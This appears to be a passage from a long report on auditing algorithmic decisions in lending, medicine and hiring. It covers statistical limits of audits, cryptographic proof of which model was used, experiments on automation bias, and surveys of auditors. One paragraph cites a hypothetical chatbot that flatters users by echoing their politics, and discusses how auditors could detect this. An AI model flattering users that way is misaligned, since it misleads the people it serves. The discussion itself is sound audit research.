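Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose 10% of the people in each labelled group actually belong to the other one, and the labelling errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions. The measured approval rates are then 59.4% and 54.6%, and the measured gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.8. The auditor needs about 1,670 people per group to detect it, or about 2,960 if 20% of the labels are wrong.

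A larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for labelling errors, so an auditor with a million applications would still find a gap very close to 4.8 points. An auditor who knows the rate of labelling errors can correct for them. The correction is harder if the errors are related to income, for example because the method tends to mislabel minority applicants who live in wealthy, mostly white areas. The estimated gap may then be too large or too small.

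### What queries can establish

Even a large, correctly labelled sample contains only the cases the auditor thought to test. One bad answer proves that a model can fail, but Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of black-box queries can rule out failures unless the auditor makes further assumptions.

Mathematical guarantees from an audit depend on assumptions such as random sampling. If an auditor draws 3,000 cases at random from the people a lender serves and finds no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the lender handles a million applications a year, it could still make nearly 1,000 such failures, and all of them might affect the same small group.

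Cen and Alur note that black-box tests work on any kind of model and let an auditor examine a system before it causes harm.

Newer methods let auditors learn more from limited access. Ferrara describes a test for an auditor who can see applicants' characteristics, their groups and a model's ranking of them, but not the model's scoring formula. The test removes the variation in both ranking and group membership that the visible characteristics explain. If the remaining variation in the two is still related, the model probably ranks similar people differently depending on their group. However, a legitimate factor that the auditor cannot see would produce the same result, so the conclusion's reliability depends on the list of characteristics.

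A model may also approve groups at equal rates while favouring one group on one characteristic and penalising it on another, because the effects can cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara calculates how much each characteristic contributed to each decision and trains a second model to predict people's groups from these contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the original model fails the test. This standard is demanding, since a lender that applies one formula to everybody can fail simply because incomes differ between groups.

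Deeper access helps an auditor find the causes of failures and rule some failures out. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect conversations in which it doesn't. An auditor with access to the model's internal calculations can check whether they represent the user's politics. If they don't, the auditor has much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't echo the user's views. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet thoroughly analyzed a large model in this way.

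An auditor with access to a model can still miss its faults by checking the wrong characteristics. Roy and colleagues built artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of every gap, then tested a method for telling whether a gap came from the model's use of proxies (characteristics that stand in for group membership) or from faulty labels. The method was right in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong list of proxies, it identified none of the 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies caused the gap, and its output contained no sign of a problem.

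Answers given to an auditor may also not represent the deployed system.

### How to prove which model was used

Cryptography can partly solve this last problem while keeping the company's model secret, by combining a commitment with a zero-knowledge proof. To make a commitment, the company computes a short digital fingerprint from the model's weights and a secret random number, then publishes the fingerprint. Outsiders cannot work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the company cannot later pass off a different model as the one it committed to. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

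A lender could use them as follows:

1. It publishes the fingerprint of its model, and an auditor examines the model with that fingerprint.
2. For each application, it computes the score and a proof that the committed model produces this score from this application.
3. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof against the published fingerprint without seeing the weights.

The auditor's findings would then apply to the model that made the decision. Dated fingerprints would also help establish when a lender replaced a faulty model, which is one of the five dates.

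The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computing they require. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers them impractical for language models with tens of billions of weights. Many credit models are far smaller, so computing is less of an obstacle for them.

Bicakci proposes remote attestation, which takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, for public agencies that use language models to help score grant applications. The model runs in a sealed-off part of a processor, and the processor signs a report on the software it loaded. The agency keeps a signed, dated record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result, and an appeal board can check it. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, this method requires trust in the processor's manufacturer.

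Neither method shows that the decision was good. Bicakci stresses that attestation proves only that the approved model processed the unaltered application and that nobody changed the result afterwards. A biased model would still pass. The proof also does not establish whether the income on the application was true, whether the training data were sound, or whether a loan officer followed the score.

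A company could in principle also prove a property of its model, such as that approval rates on a fixed set of applications differ between groups by less than five percentage points. But someone would have to vouch for that set and justify the choice of measure, and a small set would raise the sample-size problem again.

### Simple models or targeted explanations

A model with hundreds of variables is hard to understand, even for a regulator who may inspect every weight. One response is to allow only models simple enough to read in full. Blattner and colleagues built an economic model to work out when this is wise.

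In their model, a lender wants the most accurate prediction of repayment, while a regulator also wants something else, such as a smaller gap between groups. The regulator cannot take in all of a complex model, only a short explanation of it, such as a five-variable formula that approximates its scores. She can restrict the lender to simple models, which gives her full control but reduces accuracy. Or she can allow a complex model and dictate what its explanation must look like, leaving the lender free to choose the rest.

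Whether a regulator should allow complex models or require simple ones depends on what she and the organisation using the model disagree about. If they differ only over which customers or patients matter most, and there is plenty of data on everyone, an accurate complex model serves both better than a simple one. If they want different predictions for the same person, the regulator should allow the complex model whenever a few variables capture the disagreement better than they capture her own ideal model. For example, a lender may treat a credit line secured on a home as a good sign, while a regulator worried about a recession treats it as a bad one. A short explanation can cover this disagreement because it concerns only one variable. Simple models are the better choice when the disagreement is too complicated to summarise.

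The choice of explanation also matters. A general explanation uses the variables that best predict repayment, while a targeted one uses those most closely tied to the disagreement. For racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict a person's racial group.

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each person. The complex models could use all of these and the simple ones only five. The table's figures are for a lender that approves anyone whose predicted chance of repayment is at least 85%. The gap is the majority's approval rate minus that of minorities, and a lower error means better predictions.

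| What the regulator requires | Approval gap (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| A simple model | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| A complex model with a general explanation | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| A complex model with a targeted explanation | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explanation almost eliminated the gap, and predictions were more accurate than the simple model's. In a second test, where the regulator cared about losses in a recession, complex models with explanations again did better than simple ones.

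These results are a strong argument against a blanket demand for simple models in lending, but they rest on favourable conditions. Everyone in the main sample already had a card, so the approvals are hypothetical. The theory assumes that the regulator knows as much about the data as the lender does and can enforce the numbers in the explanation. The test also measures fairness only by approval rates, and when groups repay at different rates, equalising approvals leaves the groups unequal on other measures. A regulator who wanted equal true positive rates would have to work out a different target before deciding which explanation to demand.

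## Experiments on people who check a model's decisions

A loan officer or clinician usually sees only one case, the model's recommendation and perhaps some reasons for it. Unlike the regulator in Blattner and colleagues' model, they cannot dictate what an explanation contains. Lawmakers still rely on these operators to stop bad decisions. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Experiments can test whether operators catch errors and bias, because the experimenter knows which recommendations are wrong.

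An operator can accept a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Researchers need to count these errors separately, because people can become more accurate just by agreeing more often. If a model is right 75% of the time, someone who accepts every recommendation will also be right 75% of the time but will catch none of the model's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, describes a stricter measure of automation bias, which is how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing a wrong output.

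### Explanations and the detection of errors

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each person assessed 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers drew the listings from a pool in which the advice was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the overall advice. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and on the technical specifications, some saw a written explanation, and some saw both.

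| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts added | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation added | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Both added | 77% | 35% | 67% |

People who saw more information agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Across the versions with and without explanations, showing people the separate verdicts reduced the share of wrong recommendations they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8% (odds ratio 0.75, 95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.99, where 1 means no effect). Explanations had no clear effect on overriding wrong advice (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.69 to 1.20), but they improved overall accuracy because people accepted more of the correct advice.

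The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was wrong equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, but participants treated agreement as a sign that the AI was right. All four groups would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

An older series of experiments found a similar problem with a much simpler model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 laypeople online to estimate apartment prices. Most participants had a model's help and saw the same predictions, but only some of them also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 per bathroom. The main test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced.

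In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who did not (p = 0.003). A second experiment with 750 new people and lower prices gave the same result. The difference disappeared in a third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated price, except when they also saw a warning about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers suspect that the formula overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

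A warning therefore helped more than a full view of the model, but someone has to know which cases need a warning. But people who saw a formula with only two variables were the best at predicting the model's output, and the researchers used the formula to design apartments that the model would get wrong. An auditor looking for failures can do the same, while an operator with a queue of cases has less chance to.

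Clinicians also struggled to use explanations. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely three possible causes were. They first assessed two cases without AI, then six with it, including three in which the model was systematically biased. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

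| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Explanations recovered about 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, but the interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a slight harm. Clinicians still lost accuracy even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

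Explanations add little even when the model is good. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations brought it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that also found that AI assistance helped and that explanations added no further benefit. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

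The literature that Mishra and colleagues review includes an exception, in which people relied less on incorrect answers in particular when an explanation contradicted itself. An explanation may therefore help when it contains a flaw that the reader can recognise without knowing the right answer.

### Overseers of biased recommendations

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a model that discriminated. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each chose between two applicants, for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well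 one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, affected an applicant's grade.

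The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias based on nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in charts.

The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But the overrides partly served the professionals' own preferences for certain applicants, so frequent overriding was not a safeguard against discrimination.

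In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants' choices also mirrored the bias in the AI advice they received, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

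Green and Chen studied similar questions in lending and criminal justice in 2019. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) sets out the three principles they proposed: people should predict more accurately with an algorithm than without it, they should judge its accuracy and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and their use of it should be free of racial or other bias. In online experiments on loans and pretrial release, participants consistently met only the first principle. They could not judge how accurate the algorithm or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another of their pretrial experiments, in which a risk score did not improve accuracy and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in decisions.

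A recent experiment seems more encouraging. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 Americans to grant or deny parole to fictional candidates. Each person made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured how far each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group's was higher. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without AI, 16.7 with recommendations alone and 11.1 with recommendations and charts. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

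Most or all of this improvement could come from the different numbers of decisions in each condition. A participant with no bias who is right 60% of the time will still do better on one group by chance, and the gap tends to be larger when there are fewer decisions. On average it would be about 27 percentage points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The measured gaps are no larger than these. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter significantly, but an experiment with equal numbers in each condition would be much more convincing.

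### Why one case at a time rarely reveals a gap

Loan officers who check a model face the same shortage of cases. Suppose the model approves 60% of group A and 54% of group B, as in the earlier sample-size example. An officer who sees ten applicants from group B in a week can expect 5.4 approvals instead of 6, which is too small a difference to notice. Even with equal numbers from each group, an officer who handles 20 applications a day would need more than five months to see the 2,130 that the audit in that example required, and would have to keep a tally by group. If several officers share the work, each sees only some of the applications.

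The individual files also look reasonable. Suppose the model refuses an applicant from group B because her credit history is short. The officer can confirm that it is short and agree with the refusal. But the officer can't tell from her file whether the model often approves people in group A with equally short histories.

Experiments on pay discrimination, which involved no AI, show that the way people receive the evidence also affects whether they notice discrimination. The University Record's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes several studies in which students looked at data from a hypothetical company with sex discrimination in all ten departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and half saw the same data one department at a time. Those who saw the large table were much more likely to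 spot the discrimination.

A single case can reveal bias if the model openly uses a protected characteristic, as the generic AI in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. An officer could also change the applicant's group, resubmit the application and compare the results. Neither check is reliable when the model uses a proxy such as a postcode. A difference in outcomes between groups is easiest to find in the lender's combined records, and someone has to be responsible for checking them. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends continuously monitoring AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers access to data on their own performance and possible biases.

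### Having to answer for a decision

Most experiments on accountability and automation bias predate today's models and used simpler automated aids. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured automation bias, the problem that accountability was meant to solve. In a simulated flight task, 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. Half had an automated aid that told them when to act. They responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it.

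The aid did not report six of the events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events the aid gave wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always accurate.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable.

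The evidence from professional pilots is weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also varied accountability in a flight simulator, but this had no significant effect on performance, perhaps because the experimenters' instructions added little to the responsibility that professional pilots already feel. In a further analysis of the data, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation had checked it more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so this does not prove that feeling accountable made them careful.

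The effect of accountability also depends on what people must answer for. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on human judgement and distinguished accountability for the process from accountability for the outcome. A loan officer is accountable for the process if her supervisor asks how she weighed the evidence, and for the outcome if her supervisor judges her only by how many of her loans default. Process accountability tended to make people weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability could make them defend earlier choices, for example by putting more money into a failing project.

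Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability is most likely to encourage self-critical thought when people know about it before they form an opinion, and when their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. People should also not know the audience's views, because those who do tend to move towards them.

For a bank, this suggests that a supervisor should ask officers to explain a sample of their decisions, including some in which they accepted the model's advice. If the bank reviews only the overrides that ended in default, officers may learn that agreeing with the model is safer. Accountability to an employer that cares mainly about profit may also do little to reduce discrimination, since professionals in follow-up interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The interviewees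 also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Without it, neither they nor a supervisor can easily judge whether a decision was checked well.

### Supervising an automated car

A driver who supervises an automated car has seconds to notice an error and act. Victor and colleagues (2018) studied this on a test track in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed without trouble for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

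Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%, 95% confidence interval roughly 19% to 39%) still hit the object while looking at it. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise did not prevent these crashes. The researchers concluded that drivers must both see the danger and understand that they need to act. Many apparently expected the car to deal with it.

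The study is weaker evidence about trained safety drivers, whose job is to expect failures. According to The Parliament Magazine, human operators have successfully intervened when autonomous cars were getting into danger.

### Short tasks and modest stakes

Many participants in these experiments had little reason to be careful. Mishra and colleagues paid £2.50 for a session that typically took 17 minutes, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid between $1.00 and $2.50. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this affects the results. Among the studies it reviewed, nine found automation bias and four did not, and those four all tested experts on tasks that matched their work. When experts did show automation bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker than in the other studies.

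The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the overall verdict, or the verdict with an explanation, followed about 58% of the wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with the general public and reported a rate of automation bias below 10% in both groups. But that study counted only cases in which people first gave their own answer and then switched to a wrong one. Neither experiment's rate is a reliable estimate of how often bank staff or doctors miss a model's errors.

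The objection applies less to the experiments with professionals. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians on diagnoses they make at work, and explanations still did not clearly protect them from a biased model. The Joint Research Centre's professionals worked in hiring or banking and earned more if they chose well. But the clinicians assessed written cases, and a poor choice cost the hiring and banking professionals at most a few euros. A clinician on a ward can order another test or ask a colleague, and may have to explain a mistake to the patient's family.

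Checking a model can also be harder at work than in an experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, as it often does for a busy clinician or loan officer. Errors are probably rarer at work than in the experiments, where the advice was wrong in a quarter of the used-car listings and the model was biased in half of the AI-assisted hospital cases. An operator who has seen a model succeed for months has less reason to expect a mistake than a participant who sees one every few minutes.

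Differences between conditions in an experiment are more likely to carry over to professional work than the error rates are. For example, if clinicians with time to study a case gain little from an explanation, there is no obvious reason to expect busier clinicians to gain more. Researchers have to observe operators at work to learn how often they miss errors in practice. In hospitals, such studies can also show whether the missed errors harm patients.

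## How auditors do the work

An auditor, unlike a loan officer, can compare thousands of applications, ask why one group does worse, and check later whether the lender has corrected the cause. A thorough audit of a lending model would include the nine steps below. All nine produce information, and five can also create obligations under a contract, a law or the company's own rules.

| Step | Information it produces | Obligation it creates |
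|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the scope and expectations | What the auditors will test and what counts as a failure | The lender must accept limits it agreed to before seeing the results |
| 2. Map the affected groups | Whom the model could harm, and how many of them are in the data | None |
| 3. Obtain access | Decision records, documents and the model | The lender must hand over what the contract lists |
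| 4. Test accuracy and group gaps | Error rates and approval rates | None |
| 5. Review data and documents | How the lender built and changed the model | None |
| 6. Look for causes | Which faults produce a gap | None |
| 7. Report | The findings, the evidence and its limits | The board or a regulator must respond, if a rule requires it |
| 8. Assign an owner and a deadline | Who is responsible for each repair | A named person must correct the fault by a set date |
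| 9. Retest | Whether the repair worked | The finding stays open until the system passes |

### An audit of an invented lender

Suppose a lender hires auditors in January 2026 to examine how it decides on personal loans. The audit covers the application form, the model and the staff who can override it, because a fault in any of them can lead to someone being denied a loan. The lender and the auditors agree in advance to count it as a failure if any protected group's approval rate is below 80% of the comparison group's, or if the model's predicted default rate for any group's borrowers differs from the actual rate by more than one percentage point.

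The auditors read complaints and talk to debt advisers to map the affected groups, since advisers may know of problems that don't appear in the lender's data. The lender does not record ethnicity, so the auditors estimate it from names and addresses, which introduces some errors. They obtain the 2024 applications and the version of the model used to decide them. The loans approved that year have had at least a year to default.

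| Result for 2024 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 18,000 (60%) | 4,500 (45%) |
| Predicted default rate among borrowers | 5% | 5% |
| Actual default rate among borrowers | 5% | 3% |

The lender fails both tests. Group B's approval rate is 75% of group A's, and the model overestimates defaults among group B's borrowers by two points. The second test covers only people who got a loan, because nobody knows whether the others would have repaid.

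These results do not explain the gap, but the lender's documents help explain it. In December 2023 the lender began taking applications through a broker whose form had no field for how long applicants had lived at their address. The lender's software stored each blank as zero months, which the model treats as a sign of risk. The fault affected 2,000 applicants in group B and 1,200 in group A. The auditors fill in the correct figures from credit files and run the same model again. It now approves 600 more people in group B and 300 more in group A, which raises the approval rates to 51% for group B and 61% for group A.

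The ratio rises to 0.84, which is within the agreed limit. But the fault accounts for only 5 points of the 15-point gap between the groups, and the auditors should report that the other 10 remain unexplained. Their report goes to the lender's board, which assigns each finding to an executive.

| Finding | Owner | Deadline | Evidence that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software stores blanks as zero | Head of data | 30 days | The auditors submit test applications with blanks, and the software handles them correctly |
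| The fault cost 900 applicants a loan in 2024 | Head of lending | 60 days | The lender has offered each of them a new decision |
| The model overestimates defaults in group B | Head of modelling | 90 days | Predictions are within one point of actual defaults on the corrected 2024 data and, a year later, on new loans |
| A ten-point gap remains | Chief risk officer | 90 days | The auditors have reviewed a written search for less discriminatory alternatives |

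The head of data might correct the software in a day, but acting on the other findings takes longer. The 900 people come only from the 2024 data, so the head of lending must also look for later applicants the fault affected. The lender has a duty to use the findings because its contract did not end with the report.

### The 2020 framework and what changed

Many of these steps appear in an earlier framework for internal audits. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, drew on practice in aerospace, medical devices and finance. Most of them worked at Google. They wanted a company's own staff to examine a system before its release, because outside auditors usually arrive after it has already affected people. Their audit has five stages:

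1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. **Mapping.** They record who is responsible for each part of the system, interview the engineers, and start a list of ways in which it could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** They gather documents such as model cards and datasheets, which describe the training data, and note what is missing.
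4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the company's stated principles and, with the engineers, draw up a plan to reduce the risks.

Raji and colleagues applied the framework to two invented products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. Its audit could lead to more varied training data and a screen that asks users to opt in. The other was a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Its audit might lead the company to stall or cancel the project.

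The framework produces a detailed record, but it does not require the final plan to include a deadline or a retest. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine, and present internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) later extended the process at both ends. Its seven stages include discovering harms at the start and, after the tests, communicating the results and campaigning for change. The researchers collected 390 tools for auditors, such as checklists and software. Of these, 184 helped set or manage standards and 116 helped measure performance, but only 13 supported campaigning and 2 helped communicate results.

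*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes stronger obligations for companies that use AI to do AI research. An executive would be responsible for each finding and have a deadline for fixing the problem. Any restrictions the audit imposed would stay in place until the auditors had verified the fix.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents helped 71 auditors examine generative AI. The researchers then showed the audit records to four responsible AI practitioners. Besides a list of failures, the practitioners needed to know how much of the generative AI the audit had covered, how the auditors and agents had reached each finding, and whether they could reproduce a failure after a fix. Four people are too few to represent the profession, but any company would need to reproduce a failure to retest it.

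### Ethical reviews and statistical tests

Auditors use statistical tests to compare measurements with limits, and ethical reviews to judge whether a company should build or use the system at all, who it could harm, and whether it fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues compare a system that passes its technical tests but fails an ethical review to a power station that runs reliably while polluting its surroundings.

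In the photo booth example, a test can measure how often the detector misses smiles in each group labelled in the data. A reviewer might also ask whether the detector excludes autistic people, or people from cultures where a formal photograph calls for a serious face, which could happen even if it recognised every smile. For the child abuse tool, a test can count missed cases and false alarms, but those counts don't determine how to weigh a child's death against the needless separation of a family.

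*Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) uses a coin to illustrate the difference between bias and fairness. Repeated tosses can provide evidence that a coin is unbiased, but they cannot settle whether tossing a coin is a fair way to make the decision.

The invented lender faces such a question even after it repairs its software. Suppose people who have moved recently do default more often, but some of them moved because they fled a violent partner or lost their home. The auditors can calculate how much accuracy the lender's model would lose if it ignored time at an address. Someone at the lender must then decide whether to accept that loss, and must defend the decision.

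Ethical reviews are harder to repeat than statistical tests, because two panels may reach different conclusions from the same facts. Raji and colleagues want panels to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, who may notice assumptions that the engineers share. They also expect engineers to ask how much results may differ between groups. They give no figure, but suggest the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering.

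### What auditors report

Real auditors often lack the commitments that the invented lender made. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. They interviewed 10 leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Forty-three of these auditors answered questions about what they needed but could not get.

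| Unmet need | Auditors who reported it |
|---|---|
| A commitment to address problems within a set time | 28 of 43 (65%) |
| The power to require changes before launch | 23 of 43 (53%) |
| Access to reports of harm after launch | 18 of 43 (42%) |
| Access to the system's outputs or decisions | 17 of 43 (40%) |
| The ability to publish a report | 16 of 43 (37%) |

Even if the 43 auditors surveyed were a random sample, the true figure for the first row could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%. The survey also found that 80% of auditors had recommended at least one change that the organisation did not make. An auditor with a single rejected recommendation counts towards this figure, so it is not the share of recommendations that organisations rejected.

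Access depended on the auditor's relationship with the company. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of contracted auditors and 50% of independent ones did. These percentages come from very small groups, since only 16 contracted and 11 independent auditors took the survey.

Access was also among the most frequent complaints in Ojewale and colleagues' 27 interviews with 35 practitioners in North America and Europe. Some auditors relied on interfaces controlled by the companies they audited, which could raise the price or ask in advance what an auditor was looking for. One journalist thought inside access "can actually be a trap" because the company decides what the auditor sees. Journalists often preferred to collect a system's outputs themselves, but their software kept breaking when websites changed.

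Companies often exert control before an audit begins. Costanza-Chock and colleagues' respondents ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of an audit as the two biggest barriers. Interviewees said that some corporate lawyers prefer not to know whether a model discriminates, because knowing could make the company liable. A company that pays for an audit can narrow its scope. Geiger and colleagues cite HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. An auditing firm it hired found no bias, but HireVue had not let the firm examine its most controversial features, such as facial analysis.

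Laws that require audits may not solve this problem. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, studied the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, both of which regulate online platforms. They warn that traditional audit firms could weaken these audits through standardised methods, chains of subcontractors and tight timetables.

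Many audits also omit small groups. Age, sex, and race or ethnicity were the only protected characteristics that more than half of the surveyed auditors said they considered. The chief science officer of pymetrics, another hiring software company, said its clients had no legal duty to test for effects on very small groups, such as transgender and intersex people, and that sample sizes were a real problem. Even with better records, Geiger and colleagues point out, an auditor must still choose whether "race" means what people call themselves, their skin tone, or how someone else classifies them.

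Company staff describe similar pressures. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build, manage or oversee AI systems. One said that ethical checks come second to delivery dates. Another said, "Even when we see the bias, it is not always actionable", because the team must still deliver the product. The interviews suggest why a fault may persist after staff detect it, though nine are too few to show how common this is.

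*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. It found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but that training and support from employers were still inadequate.

Surveys of auditors cannot show how many faults the auditors missed, whether their recommendations were sound, or how long repairs took. A company may have had a good reason to reject a recommendation, but these surveys rarely include the company's side. Auditors also have an interest in some of the policies they are asked about. In Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey, 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, a requirement that would create more work for auditors.

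The researchers could rarely check what people told them. For example, 65% of auditors said they examined combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together. But when the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven gave any documentation and only four linked to results. Most of the wider literature has the same weakness. Of the 161 studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

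Published audit reports provide firmer evidence, though they too are the auditors' own accounts. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of reports under the Digital Services Act, notes that researchers cannot verify whether auditors followed the procedures they described. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent the auditors from giving interviews.

### How DNA laboratories met a standard but not its purpose

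Jin and colleagues used audit reports in this way in their study of DNA software, described earlier. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim that the suspect contributed to the sample. An analyst must first estimate how many people's DNA the sample contains, and a wrong estimate can change the result.

The standard, ASB 018, is meant to assure courts that the whole process is reliable, including the analyst's part. But two of the five laboratories' reports, from Palm Beach and Maryland, describe tests that used the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate, which makes those tests easier than real casework. In one New York audit, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then excluded some true contributors.

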